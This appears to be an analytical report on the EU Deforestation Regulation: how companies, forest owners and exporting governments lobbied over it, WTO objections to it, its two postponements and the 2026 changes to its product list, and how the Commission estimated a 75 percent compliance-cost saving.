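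### Why a certificate does not prove compliance

Suppose the importer's 400 plots all have certificates from the Round Table on Responsible Soy, a private scheme. An auditor has visited the farms, checked land documents and land clearing, and may have recorded the boundaries. The importer can use this material in its risk assessment if it meets the same requirements as any other information. The European Commission's *Guidance document for the regulation on deforestation free products* (2026) has a chapter on how to use certification in this way. But if one of the plots turns out to have been forest in 2021, the importer is responsible even though the plot is certified.

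Certification schemes and the law often have different requirements. The palm oil and soy schemes offer mass balance certificates, which do not establish where the oil or beans in a particular cargo came from. A scheme may also have a stricter cut-off date than the law but not check whether the grower complied with tax or labour rules. An importer would have to check which legal requirements the scheme's standard covers, then meet the rest separately.

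Another reason for the rule is that companies usually pay for their own certification. If a certificate were enough to satisfy the law, they would have reason to choose the least demanding scheme. Because the importer remains liable, it has a reason to prefer an auditor who finds problems. The drawback is that growers who have already paid for certification may have to supply much of the same evidence again.

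The law accepts one kind of document as automatic proof that wood is legal, a valid licence issued under the EU's agreements with timber-exporting countries. The importer must still show separately that the wood is deforestation-free.

### What the Timber Regulation left behind

The Deforestation Regulation takes its due diligence steps from the Timber Regulation. Under the older law, importers usually had to identify only the country where wood was harvested, and sometimes the region or logging concession. They kept their records on their own premises, and inspectors had no central register for choosing whom to visit. The new law's coordinates and database are meant to fix these problems. The Timber Regulation ends on 30 December 2026, but it will apply for three more years to wood harvested before 29 June 2023.

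The Commission's 2021 proposal gave large traders the same duties as importers to stop them from hiding behind front firms, but the December 2025 amendment removed those duties. A large buyer could once more leave the importing to a small company with few assets, which would file the statement and might no longer exist when inspectors arrived. The EU seems to be aware of the danger, since the amendment requires the Commission to examine the role of downstream companies in its review of the law, due by June 2030.

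The right of outsiders to report breaches also comes from the Timber Regulation, but the new law strengthens it. Anyone may send the authorities a "substantiated concern", a reasoned claim based on verifiable evidence. The authorities must assess it and normally reply with reasons within 30 days. Governments must protect the sender's identity, and people with a sufficient interest can go to court if the authorities fail to act.

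According to the European Commission, a complaint to a company about illegal logging must connect the logging to that company's purchases. Evidence of illegal logging in a country where the company buys is not enough. Campaigners may find this connection hard to make because the public can see the data in the EU's database only in anonymous form. Someone who finds a newly cleared soy field on a satellite image may still be unable to tell which importer bought the beans.

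## Companies, forest owners and exporting governments: who wanted what

Most companies that lobbied over the Deforestation Regulation said they wanted some kind of law, but they disagreed about how strict it should be. A company's view depended largely on whether it could reuse work it had already done. A chocolate maker that had mapped its cocoa farms could use the maps to comply. Soy traders had invested in certificates that the EU would not accept as proof, and they would have to change how they stored and shipped beans. European forest owners mainly saw new paperwork, and exporting countries faced a law they had no vote on.

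### Grain traders, oil mills and feed makers

Three Brussels associations represent the companies that import soy into Europe and process it. COCERAL represents grain and oilseed traders, FEDIOL the mills that crush oilseeds, and FEFAC the makers of animal feed. On a website about soy, the three say their members deliver all the soy that farmers, food processors and other industries use. Cargill, Bunge and Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) had seats on the boards of two of the associations, according to *Soya giants lobbied against deforestation rules during COP26* (2022), an article by Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigative unit.

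The associations accepted the idea of a compulsory law early. When Parliament asked for one in October 2020, they agreed in their *COCERAL, FEDIOL & FEFAC statement on EP report on EU legal framework* (2020) that mandatory due diligence could speed up change in high-risk supply chains. But they opposed letting victims sue companies and wanted national governments to keep control of penalties. Otherwise, they argued, companies would leave high-risk regions to avoid lawsuits, and buyers who cared less about forests would replace them.

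In April 2021 the associations proposed, in *Mandatory Due Diligence as a part of the Smart Mix*, that every company in the supply chain should have to set up a process and "do their utmost" to avoid or reduce harm. An importer that checked carefully and still bought soy from newly cleared land would presumably have complied. The Commission went further and proposed banning such goods and using due diligence to enforce the ban. After the EU adopted the law in 2023, COCERAL, FEDIOL and FEFAC could accurately say that they had "supported an EU regulation introducing mandatory due diligence", though they had also opposed most of the rules that make the law strict.

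COCERAL, FEDIOL and FEFAC objected mainly to keeping verified soy physically separate from other soy. On 10 November 2021, a week before the Commission published its proposal, they wrote to Frans Timmermans, the commissioner responsible for climate policy (the letter is misdated 2020). They said that ports and producing regions lacked the separate silos, trucks and ships this would need, and that separate supply chains for soy existed only for premium products such as organic beans. In mid-2022, the *Joint COCERAL, FEDIOL, and FEFAC Reaction to the Council General Approach* added crushing lines and port loading to the list and predicted that operators in most large ports would decide against the investment.

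The associations wanted to keep mass balance, which lets traders mix certified beans with uncertified ones. They argued that this rewards good farmers in risky regions at low cost, while a separate European supply chain would push importers towards low-risk countries and leave the rest of the crop to China.

The warning about China is sound, since a trader can comply by sending Europe the deforestation-free beans it already has and selling the rest elsewhere. The case for mass balance is weaker, because the industry had long relied on it, yet zu Ermgassen and colleagues found that companies with pledges had not reduced their exposure to deforestation in the Cerrado.

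Europe may also import little soy linked to deforestation. Nico Muzi, formerly of Mighty Earth, told Unearthed that about 90 percent of the soy entering Europe was already free of deforestation and other land conversion. A survey by the Dutch sustainable-trade foundation IDH, listed on the associations' website, put the deforestation-free share at only 19 percent in 2018. Both figures could be right if IDH counted only verified soy. Most of the traders' costs would then come from proving that beans are deforestation-free and keeping them separate from other beans, and little from finding new farms to buy from.

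Traders also resisted tracing soy to the plot where it was grown. Their letter warned that farmers might refuse to share coordinates and that national laws might forbid it. Traders who fill a ship together would have to show each other where they buy and how much, which would hurt companies that compete partly by knowing suppliers their rivals do not.

The associations proposed tracing soy to a "production area" instead, with satellite monitoring and checks on the ground. In their *Joint COCERAL, FEDIOL, and FEFAC Statement*, a response to a vote in Parliament's environment committee, they said this would be enough to prove negligible risk, especially with yearly audits.

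Suppose an area has 300 soy farms. If satellite images show no clearing there since 2020, knowing the area is as good as knowing the plot. But if six of the farms have cleared forest, an importer that knows only the area cannot tell whether its cargo includes beans from those farms. So the proposal works well only where nobody has been clearing forest.

Some smallholders wanted plot tracing, although the associations said it would shut smallholders out. Unearthed reported that groups representing nearly 35,000 cocoa farmers in Côte d'Ivoire wrote in support of geolocation because it could help to secure electronic payments and cut out middlemen. The groups accused the companies opposing it of defending their own control over the trade. The European Cocoa Association, which the groups singled out, denied that it opposed tracing or mapping farms.

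Unearthed also pointed out that the letter to Timmermans went out eight days after Cargill, Bunge and ADM signed a statement at the COP26 climate summit committing to halt forest loss. All three companies defended the association's position. ADM, for example, said the Commission's plan would create a "two-tier market", with one standard for Europe and another for everyone else.

| Issue | What the associations wanted | The law as adopted |
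|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | A duty to do one's utmost | A ban on goods unless the remaining risk is negligible |
| Mixing verified and other goods | Allowed, under mass balance | Forbidden |
| Tracing | To a production area | To the plot |
| Country ratings | None; companies assess their own suppliers | Three risk levels |
| Penalties | A matter for member states | A matter for member states, within EU requirements |
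| Lawsuits by victims | No new right to sue | No new right to sue |
| Maize and other ecosystems | Left out until the EU has studied the effects | Left out, for later review |

The associations did fairly well on liability and scope but lost on mixing and tracing, which probably affected their costs most. In their *Joint Reaction to the Provisional Deal between European Parliament and Council*, they welcomed the 18 months to prepare and the lighter inspections for low-risk countries, but said the tracing rules could drive investment out of high-risk areas.

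The argument over the same rules continued in May 2026, when the Commission published new guidance and answers to companies' questions as a "simplification package" but did not propose amending the law. The associations objected in *The EUDR Simplification Package is Insufficient to Deliver Legal Certainty* (2026) that guidance has no legal force, and asked for a targeted amendment.

The associations have a point that the Commission's advice is not legally binding. An importer that follows it when declaring the contents of a silo, for example, could still lose in court if a judge reads the law differently. But an amendment could also reopen the rules on mixing and tracing, which the associations had opposed from the start.

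Some of their complaints were about the database. Companies can upload at most 25 megabytes of data, can group statements only once, and have only 72 hours to correct one. The size limit should rarely affect an importer with a few hundred plots. By a rough estimate, the outline of a plot with 20 corners takes up less than a kilobyte, so 25 megabytes would hold tens of thousands. A palm oil company with many thousands of smallholders and detailed boundaries could reach the limit.

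### Chocolate makers and other brands

Chocolate makers were among the law's most consistent corporate supporters. In May 2021 a group including Ferrero, Mars, Mondelēz and Nestlé said that common rules would "create a level playing field, eliminate free riders and close loopholes", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cocoa & chocolate manufacturers reaffirm support for EU mandatory due diligence*. They were talking about a broader EU law on human rights and the environment, but the argument applies equally well to deforestation. In WWF's *Statement of support from businesses for an effective EU law*, other companies asked directly for a deforestation law and urged Britain to go beyond a test of legality, so that goods produced to lower standards would not simply move to another market.

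The Institute of Development Studies' *The EUDR, and collaborating for just trade policy*, which draws on interviews with businesses, offers some reasons. Tony's Chocolonely already charges more for chocolate with an ethical reputation and probably meets some of the requirements, so the law should cost it less than it costs its competitors. Mars, Mondelēz and Nestlé face a harder choice because many of their customers are very sensitive to price. Staff who deal with consumers may want the company to support the law while the finance and supply departments are more reluctant. Nestlé has also been the target of campaigns over its environmental record and may not want to appear to oppose the law.

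Cocoa beans cost many times as much per tonne as soybeans, so the same spending per tonne on tracing raises their price by a smaller percentage. However, tracing cocoa usually costs more because the plots are so small.

By late 2024 these companies had spent money preparing for the law, and they began to argue that changing it would punish them for doing so. In October the Cocoa Coalition (2024), a group of chocolate companies and civil society organisations, said it had consistently supported the law and opposed reopening its substance. The group appears to have accepted the first one-year delay, but it worried that new negotiations would "jeopardise the significant investments our member companies have made", as quoted in Confectionery Production's *Cocoa Coalition of Ferrero, Mars, Mondelez and Nestlé urges EU*.

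Three weeks later, Nestlé, Ferrero and about 50 other large companies opposed any delay, according to Agence Europe's *Companies oppose postponement of application of regulation on imported deforestation*. Doneva (2024) emphasised in *Major brands urge EU to stick to deforestation law's original start date* that they were also concerned that moving the date would give opponents a chance to rewrite the rest of the law. The same day, the European People's Party proposed 15 amendments, which would have doubled the delay and created a category of countries with no risk.

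The brands repeated the argument through 2025 as the second delay approached. In July a group of companies and trade associations warned in *We need legal certainty, stability and predictability on the EU Deforestation Regulation* that reopening the law would "penalize those who have invested in doing the right thing". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre listed the trader Olam Agri, the cocoa processor Barry Callebaut and the plantation company Socfin among the signatories, so support extended beyond companies that sell to shoppers.

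In October, 26 companies and organisations told Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, that another delay would be unfair to businesses that had already invested, as ESG Today's *Nestlé, Mars, Other Companies Warn Against Another Delay* reports. In the earlier example of two soy importers, each extra year without a law saves the careless importer €120,000 that the careful one is already paying.

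More than 30 companies and other organisations made a similar appeal in November. On 3 December a larger group published ClientEarth's *Companies, Investors and Civil Society Unite Behind Call on the European Commission* (2025), which opposed any further delay or weakening. Global Canopy's *Feedback to the public consultation on proposed changes to the EUDR* (2026) cites this statement and its 120 or more signatories as evidence of "widespread support among businesses, investors and the public". But the statement is weak evidence of what most businesses think, because the signatories include campaign groups and investors, and all of them chose to take part.

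Supporters of the law also wanted less paperwork, and proposed cutting the number of due diligence statements while keeping tracing intact, according to ESG Today's *Nestlé, Mars Warn that Delaying EU Deforestation Law Would Create Uncertainty, Disengagement*. Since the December 2025 amendment, a chocolate maker that buys its cocoa from an EU importer has had little to do beyond keeping records, so it can support the law at low direct cost. If it imports the beans itself, it still has to carry out full due diligence.

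### Forest owners, farmers and the wood and paper trades

The zero-deforestation pledges were mostly about tropical farm goods, so European forest owners had less earlier work to reuse, though some held certificates for their wood. Their main difficulty is the fixed cost. Suppose a forest owner sells logs worth €3,000 every few years and needs €100 worth of time to learn the rules and file a declaration. That takes 3 percent of the sale. The soybean importer has far more to do but can spread the cost over a €12 million cargo. (The forest owner's numbers are invented too.)

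The amendment reduced the filing burden on small producers in low-risk countries by letting them file once. In a joint statement published by the Confederation of European Forest Owners (CEPF, 2026), forest owners and farmers welcomed that change and called the one-year postponement helpful, but asked for further simplification because of rising costs and uncertain markets.

Livestock farmers complain about competition from imported meat. An EU farmer who raises chickens on imported soy has to buy feed that complies with the law, or at least pay what feed makers charge for it. Chicken is not a covered product, so a foreign farmer can feed birds on soy from newly cleared land and sell the meat in Europe. COCERAL, FEDIOL and FEFAC raised this in their 2021 letter, and it is one of their better arguments. While the law removes an unfair advantage among soy importers, it gives foreign meat producers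 a new one. The EU could correct this by covering imported chicken and pork, which would protect more forest than loosening the rules on feed.

In April 2026, farm, forest, feed and vegetable oil groups used a joint statement, FEFAC's *EUDR Simplification* (2026), to ask the EU to take the time necessary to address their concerns. FEFAC also lists sawmills, poultry producers, and makers of wooden pallets and surfactants (the cleaning agents in detergents) as signatories. In June, a similar alliance, joined by timber traders, asked for urgent action in the European Landowners' Organisation's *Urgent Action Needed to Preserve EU Competitiveness and Supply Chains* (2026). Both statements stressed European competitiveness.

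These groups could agree that the law needed changing but want different changes. For example, a small forest owner gains nothing from permission to mix soybeans, and an oil mill gains little from simpler forms for selling logs.

Paper and packaging companies did not want to pass reference numbers down the whole supply chain. A December 2025 joint statement on the website of FEFCO, which represents makers of corrugated board, said that companies should not have to. The amendment adopted that month ends this duty after the first buyer. Printers gained more, because Parliament voted to remove printed products from the law. We Mean Business Coalition's *WMBC Response to EU Parliament Vote on EUDR* criticised this exemption and the law's second delay for undermining business confidence in EU policy.

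### Exporting governments' objections

Exporting governments have criticised the law at the World Trade Organization (WTO) since the Commission proposed it in 2021. At a meeting in May 2024, countries including Brazil, Indonesia, Ecuador, Australia, New Zealand and the United States asked for a delay, according to Agence Europe's *A number of WTO members ask EU to delay applying its rules*.

Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia object that the EU made the law alone, although it mostly affects other countries. For example, the EU rejects soy grown on land deforested since 2020, even where Brazil's Forest Code allowed the clearing. Berning and Sotirov call this kind of arrangement "surrogate accountability", because an outside institution holds companies to account on behalf of people who have no control over that institution, such as a cocoa farmer in Ghana who loses a buyer because of the law but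 cannot vote against the politicians who passed it.

The EU can reply that it regulates only its own market and holds its own farmers to the same conditions. A Brazilian landowner may still clear the land and sell the soy to China. That reply is reasonable for soy, which has other large buyers, but less so for cocoa from a country that sells most of its crop to Europe.

Ziegert, Berning and colleagues (2025), in *Meshing or Clashing Gears?*, suggest the more practical test of how well the law fits the environmental rules producing countries already have. They argue that rules that reinforce each other would protect more forest than two separate systems.

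Exporting countries also have a historical grievance. European countries cleared much of their forest long before the regulation's 2020 cutoff, so their farmers can use that land freely. A country that still has large forests must give up more if it wants to sell the same crops to Europe. The Institute of Development Studies connects this to the principle, accepted in UN climate talks, that countries have different responsibilities depending on their past contribution to the problem. That principle is hard to reconcile with trade law, which generally requires a government to treat its trading partners alike.

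The second objection is about smallholders' costs. Industry bodies such as the Global Coffee Platform have warned that the law could exclude small growers, who already struggled with the demands of private certification. According to the Institute of Development Studies, Papua New Guinea's government is making whole supply chains deforestation-free, so farmers there could have to meet the European standard even if they sell their crops elsewhere.

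Campaigners reply that producing countries are already adapting. Environmental Action Germany's *The EU Deforestation Regulation* points to national cocoa tracing systems in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, an EU-supported programme for cocoa and coffee smallholders in Cameroon, and the mapping of coffee farms in Kenya. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are also expanding their tracing systems. These projects suggest that compliance is feasible, but they don't show who should pay for it. Governments may be building farm registers because they want them or because they need to keep their European buyers.

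The third complaint is unequal treatment. The United States and every EU member are rated low risk, while Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Côte d'Ivoire are rated standard risk. The EU says it bases the ratings on scientific data, and a country that loses little forest probably needs less checking. But the one-time declaration for small producers in low-risk countries has increased the difference in treatment, and it mainly helps growers inside the EU.

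Countries with wealthier farmers complained mostly about the burden of compliance. In a WTO document described by Third World Network, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said they shared the EU's wish to address deforestation but questioned its approach. A low-risk rating helps their exporters only partly, because importers still need the coordinates of every plot.

The EU agreed in 2025 to discuss American concerns about the law as part of a trade agreement, which gave other exporters a new argument. FoodNavigator-Asia's *Indonesia's WTO winning streak could threaten EUDR viability* (2025) quotes a warning that the EU would have to extend any special treatment to Indonesia and Malaysia or risk a legal challenge.

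### What trade law has and has not settled

No government appears to have brought a WTO case against the Deforestation Regulation itself. Governments have repeatedly questioned it in WTO committees, most recently in June 2025, when Brazil and others raised questions, according to another Third World Network report. But these committees cannot rule that a law is illegal. A government would have to open a formal dispute for a panel to decide.

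The palm oil rulings that critics often cite concerned EU biofuel rules, not the Deforestation Regulation. In 2018 the EU restricted how much crop-based biofuel member states could count towards their renewable energy targets and planned to phase out palm oil biofuel by 2030. Indonesia and Malaysia each challenged this. In Malaysia's case, the WTO found that the EU had discriminated against palm oil, according to Eco-Business' *In landmark deforestation case, WTO finds EU discriminated against palm oil*. One panellist said the EU appeared to have singled out palm oil even though other crops, such as soy, seemed to carry similar risks.

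Indonesia asked in March 2026 for permission to retaliate because the EU had missed its deadline to comply, according to WTO Center's *Indonesia seeks WTO approval to suspend concessions to EU* (2026). The EU objected. It said it had amended the biofuel rules on 10 April to comply with the ruling in Malaysia's case, according to *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

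The Deforestation Regulation would be harder to attack on the same ground, because it covers seven commodities and applies to European producers too. Berning and Sotirov note that the EU included domestic goods partly to comply with WTO law. A challenger would probably argue that soybeans from old fields and from newly cleared ones are the same product, so the EU cannot ban one and admit the other. The EU would then have to rely on an exception for conserving natural resources. That exception does not cover rules that discriminate arbitrarily between countries or serve as disguised trade restrictions.

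Critics disagree about what could make the law discriminatory. EUIdeas' *Delaying the EU Deforestation Regulation* (2025) argues that the law is too uniform and that the EU should recognise national measures that protect forests equally well. FoodNavigator-Asia quoted a warning that the law's uniformity is its best defence and that exceptions would weaken it.

An older case suggests that both could be right. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body faulted the United States for requiring shrimp exporters to adopt essentially its own sea-turtle protections, whatever their circumstances. It accepted the rules in 2001, after the United States agreed to recognise other programmes that were equally effective. The EU could therefore probably recognise equivalent protection in Brazil or Indonesia, provided any country could qualify on the same terms. An arrangement open only to the United States would be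 much riskier.

But equivalence would be difficult in practice. The EU's timber agreements were also meant to let exporting countries vouch for their own goods, but only Indonesia reached that stage.

A formal case would also be slow. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019, and a legal analyst quoted by Third World Network expected no early resolution. Governments could get results sooner by asking Brussels for more time, as both postponements showed.

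### Did companies with strong pledges support the law?

The public record only partly shows what companies wanted. Ferrero, Mars and Nestlé supported binding rules. Cargill, Bunge and ADM also had zero-deforestation pledges, but they defended their associations' attempts to weaken the proposal. A pledge therefore did not reliably indicate a company's position on the law. Before the proposal came out, Greenpeace (2021) had already accused many companies with such pledges of lobbying to weaken it.

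A company's place in the supply chain seems to be a better guide to what it wanted. Britain had the same split in 2021, when it was preparing its own law. Earthsight's *Agribusiness lobby seeking to tame planned UK imported deforestation law* (2021) used government documents to show that trade bodies for beef, soy and palm oil were reluctant to back mandatory due diligence or penalties, while consumer goods companies wanted a stronger bill. Brands face pressure from shoppers and campaigners, while traders have to pay for the separate silos. Olam Agri was an exception, a trader that supported the EU law.

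*Smart mix politics* (2024) examined business lobbying on the Deforestation Regulation and found that companies' preferences ranged from conservative to progressive. Some companies wanted to protect the voluntary schemes they had invested in, but not all of them opposed binding rules.

*Smart‐Mix or Stupid Assurances?* (Gustafsson, Bartley and colleagues, 2025) found four ways in which companies used voluntary efforts when lobbying on the EU's broader due diligence directive. Some cited these efforts as a reason not to have a binding law. Some wanted the law to adopt voluntary standards, others wanted private certificates to count as compliance, and still others wanted binding rules to protect the advantage of companies that had moved first. The directive's final text mostly reflected the demands for voluntary standards and private assurance. The soy associations made a similar demand, that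 the Deforestation Regulation allow mass balance, but did not get it.

The best test would compare companies in the same trade, and at the same point in the supply chain, whose pledges differed in strength. None of these studies appears to report such a comparison. The letters from 2024 and 2025 cannot replace it, because by then companies had spent money preparing for the law, which would have given those with no earlier pledge the same reason to resent a delay. Positions from before the proposal are better evidence. The chocolate makers' 2021 statement suggests that some companies wanted binding rules before they had spent money on complying with them.

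## How the start date moved from 2024 to 2026

Companies originally had to comply with the Deforestation Regulation from 30 December 2024. Each delay required an amending law, which members of Parliament and national governments could use to try to change other parts of the text. They changed only the dates in 2024, but in 2025 they also changed which companies have to file due diligence statements and which products the law covers.

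### The 2024 postponement

On 2 October 2024, 89 days before the law was due to apply, the Commission proposed delaying it by a year. In a press release republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), the Commission cited feedback from international partners about how prepared they were. It described its own tools as "technically ready" and the extra year as a phasing-in period.

"Technically ready" overstated how far preparations had got. On the same day, the Commission published company guidance that Baker McKenzie's *EU Commission proposes a 12 month extension to implementation* (2024) calls "long-awaited". The database for due diligence statements opened on 4 December, less than four weeks before companies would have had to use it. The first country ratings came in May 2025, almost five months after the original start date.

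Many governments had asked for more time. *EU lawmakers seek change to deforestation law and approve delay* (Blenkinsop, 2024) lists complaints from 20 EU countries, some companies, and non-EU countries including Brazil, Indonesia and the United States. Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, had also called for a delay. The Council backed the proposed delay on 16 October, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Parliament votes to postpone deforestation regulation*.

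In Parliament, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) had proposed 15 amendments. On the morning of the vote, 14 November, it withdrew six, including a two-year delay and exemptions for traders. Two accounts of what it got in return differ, but could both be true. *EU vote on deforestation sanctions alliance between EPP and extreme right* (De La Feld, 2024) reports that Christine Schneider, the EPP member behind the amendments, cited promises from the Commission to revise its guidance and avoid duplicate paperwork. *European Parliament adopts position on a one-year postponement of deforestation regulation* (Agence Europe) reports that Pascal Canfin of the liberal group Renew Europe described a deal in which Renew agreed not to oppose the final text.

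The most important remaining amendments created a fourth class of countries, labelled "no risk". A country or region would have qualified if its forest area had stayed stable or grown since 1990 and it had signed the Paris climate agreement and international conventions on human rights and preventing deforestation. De La Feld reports that companies could have imported from these countries without any new obligations, while Agence Europe mentions simplified procedures. The test appears to have used total forest area, so a country could have cleared natural forest and still qualified by planting trees elsewhere. Pledges of zero *net* deforestation have the same weakness.

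The amendment creating the new class passed by 306 votes to 303, and three related ones passed by margins of three or five. Another amendment failed by 309 to 311, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Deforestation Regulation*. A fault in the electronic system prevented some members on the left from voting on certain amendments, which could have changed the result given such small margins. Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, refused to rerun all the votes.

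Parliament then approved the whole package by 371 votes to 240, with 30 abstentions. Opponents were voting against the no-risk class as well as the delay, so the result doesn't measure opposition to the delay alone. The roll call on HowTheyVote.eu shows that the EPP and the three groups to its right cast 326 of the 371 votes in favour. The Socialists, Greens and Left voted almost unanimously against, and Renew split three ways.

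National governments rejected the amendments. At a meeting of EU ambassadors, they insisted on the Commission's original proposal, Vasques and Fortuna (2024) reported on 20 November in *EU: Member States reject proposed amendments to deforestation law*. Canfin had expected this, partly because France, Germany, Finland, Sweden and Romania would disagree over which of them counted as no-risk. The EPP was also under time pressure, because the original law would have applied in full if Parliament and the Council had not agreed by 30 December.

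Parliament's negotiators gave up the no-risk class, and the Commission promised to reduce paperwork without changing the rules. On 17 December, members approved the delay on its own by 546 votes to 97, with 7 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament postpones Deforestation Regulation by one year* (2024). That was 175 more votes in favour than in November. Only 78 members had missed the November vote, so roughly a hundred or more of the new supporters must have opposed the package or abstained then. The EU published the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2024/3234, on 23 December, a week before companies would have had to comply.

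### The 2025 postponement

The Commission's forecasts of traffic on its database rose sharply during 2025. The Commission later estimated that about 352,000 companies were importers and that businesses handled an average of 42 shipments a year. If importers filed a statement for each shipment, they would file nearly 15 million a year, in addition to the statements that large processors and retailers owed under the original law. In September, Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, warned that the system might not cope and raised the possibility of another year's delay.

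The formal proposal of 21 October was milder. Large and medium companies would still have had to comply from 30 December 2025, with a six-month grace period before inspections and enforcement. Only micro and small businesses would have had a later start date, moved from 30 June to 30 December 2026. The Commission also proposed that only the first company to sell a product in the EU should file a full statement. The Commission seems to have thought that, with fewer filings, the database could be ready for larger companies on time.

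Parliament and the Council wanted a longer delay. On 19 November, EU ambassadors backed a further one-year delay and outlined changes to soften the law (Euronews, 2025). On 26 November, Parliament voted down a motion to reject the Commission's proposal by 526 votes to 134 (HowTheyVote.eu). Socialists voted 118 to 7 against the motion, so opposition to the proposal as a whole came mainly from the Greens, the Left and about half of Renew.

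With 402 votes in favour, Parliament then adopted its own version, which gave all companies a year's delay. Euronews reports that the vote split the centrist majority and that the EPP again voted with the conservatives and the far right. The European Parliament's *Deforestation Regulation* (2025) lists 211 votes against and 11 abstentions, but the number of opponents is uncertain because these figures imply that 42 fewer members voted than in the rejection vote the same day.

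Negotiators reached a deal on 4 December. Cater (2025) writes in *EU to delay anti-deforestation law. Again* that the Commission "bowed to pressure" from Parliament and the Council, which fits the difference between its October proposal and the final dates. Parliament approved the deal on 17 December by 405 votes to 242, with 8 abstentions, and the Council completed its vote the next day (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2025). The EU published Regulation (EU) 2025/2650 on 23 December, again a week before the previous deadline.

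Two and a half times as many members opposed this final text as had opposed the one a year earlier. This time, besides moving the dates, the amendment reduced many companies' filing duties and removed books, newspapers and other printed products from the law. It also required the Commission to review the law within four months, by 30 April 2026, and propose further legislation "where appropriate".

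| Company | Original date | After the 2024 amendment | After the 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and medium companies | 30 December 2024 | 30 December 2025 | 30 December 2026 |
| Micro and small operators | 30 June 2025 | 30 June 2026 | 30 June 2027 |
| Micro and small operators selling products already under the Timber Regulation | 30 December 2024 | 30 December 2025 | 30 December 2026 |

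The timber exception applies because these businesses already had to carry out due diligence on their wood. An operator qualifies for the 2027 date only if it was established as a micro or small business by the end of 2024. Small companies further down the supply chain do not get the extra six months, according to *Breakdown* (2025), a comparison of the old and new texts.

### The 2026 review

The European Commission published its review on 4 May 2026. It had received more than 110 submissions containing over 750 questions and comments. Some respondents again wanted a class of countries with no risk, now called "zero-risk". The Commission declined to propose another amendment to the main text, arguing that companies needed stable rules.

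The Commission instead changed the list of covered products through a delegated act, a measure it can adopt under powers granted by an existing law. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but cannot amend it, so the Commission could adjust the list without giving them another chance to rewrite the rest of the regulation.

The draft added instant coffee, soap and some other palm oil derivatives, and frozen cattle tongues. Without the change, a company importing coffee beans would have had to trace them to the farm, but a competitor importing instant coffee would not. The Commission worried that such gaps would move deforestation to other supply chains without reducing it.

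The draft also removed retreaded tyres and leather. Dropping leather is harder to defend on environmental grounds. The European Commission acknowledges in the memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2026 amending Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) that keeping leather would have had significant environmental benefits at a relatively low compliance cost. It gives two main reasons for removing leather. Hides are worth little compared with meat, so leather companies have little power to demand information from their suppliers. And because the law covered leather but not finished leather goods, it could have encouraged manufacturers to make those goods outside the EU.

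The Commission could have solved the second problem by also covering finished leather goods. It chose to narrow the law instead, partly because of the load on the database, whose limited capacity had already contributed to the delay. The Commission plans to reconsider leather in the general review due in 2030.

### How the Commission calculated a 75 percent saving

The European Commission estimates that all the simplifications since 2023 will cut companies' annual compliance costs by about 75 percent, from €8.1 billion to €2.0 billion. For each type of company, it multiplied the number of companies by an assumed average cost, then adjusted the figures for each change in the rules.

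| Assumption | Original law | After simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost for an importer buying from standard- or high-risk countries | €10,000 | About €8,930 if it files once a year |
| Share of importers assigned half that cost because they buy from low-risk countries | 20% | 51% |
| Annual cost for a small producer in a low-risk country | €500 | About 95% lower |
| Annual cost for processors and retailers further down the chain | Same unit costs as importers | 5% of the original cost or less |
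| Number of importing companies covered | 352,000 | 275,000 |

The Commission calculated the saving from annual filing by assuming that reporting makes up about 11 percent of due diligence costs. A company that files one statement instead of 42 avoids 41/42 of its reporting costs, or 10.7 percent of the total. A small producer saves much more because the Commission expects it to update its declaration only once every 20 years.

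The 75 percent is therefore a saving across all companies, and few importers of Brazilian soy would save nearly that much. Brazil is still a standard-risk country, and the importer still has to map every plot. On the Commission's assumptions, such an importer saves only about 11 percent. Most of the total saving comes from small producers, whose paperwork largely disappears, and from products that the law no longer covers.

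The starting figure of €8.1 billion for the original law is also much higher than the Commission's 2021 estimate of €158 million to €2.35 billion a year, because the Commission had assumed that only half of importers would have extra due diligence costs and had left out many processors, retailers and EU producers. The remaining €2.0 billion is close to the top of the 2021 range, which means that much of the reduction came from costs the Commission had not counted when it proposed the law.

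All of these costs are estimates made before the law applied. The €10,000 is the middle figure in an assumed range from €1,000 to €15,000. The calculation leaves out one-off spending on IT systems, staff training and new procedures.

### Where the law stood in early December 2026

The Commission adopted the new product list on 13 July 2026, along with technical rules for the database, according to the European Commission's *EUDR* (2026). Preferred by Nature's *EU Deforestation Regulation* reports that the consultation on the list had drawn 4,785 submissions. The final version also dropped soybeans for sowing, vulcanised rubber articles, conveyor belts, and seats for cars and aircraft. Companies selling the newly added products have until 30 December 2027 to comply.

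Parliament and the Council had two months to object to the list. The EU published it on 17 September as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2102, and the removals took effect the next day, according to *EUDR product scope changes are official* (2026) by Coolset, which sells compliance software. The database had reopened in late June after closing to build in the amended rules. The Commission has until 30 December to publish a contingency plan for outages longer than an hour, including a reference number that companies can use while the system is down.

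No third postponement followed. In September, Condon reported in *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* (2026) that a webinar for Australian exporters had apparently removed any doubt that the law would go ahead. By 30 October, Euronews was looking ahead to enforcement in *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026). In early December, the start date was still 30 December 2026. The earlier amendments had taken about twelve and nine weeks from proposal to publication, so a new one would have had to pass in less than half the time.

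### Why the EU delayed the law twice

Late guidance helps explain the 2024 postponement. Companies had 18 months to prepare, but the Commission published important guidance with less than three months left. Late guidance explains the 2025 postponement less well, because by then the Commission had issued two versions of its guidance document and four versions of its answers to companies' questions. The 2025 amendment made parts of these obsolete, so companies had to wait until May 2026 for new advice, and until July for versions in languages other than English.

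The evidence that unready systems caused the delays is more mixed. In 2024 the database opened just in time, but the Commission did not cite it as a reason for the delay. In 2025 the capacity problem was probably real, since the Commission later closed the database to rework it and expanded its capacity. This problem explains why the EU cut the number of filings, but it does not fully explain the extra year for large companies, which the Commission had not asked for in its October proposal.

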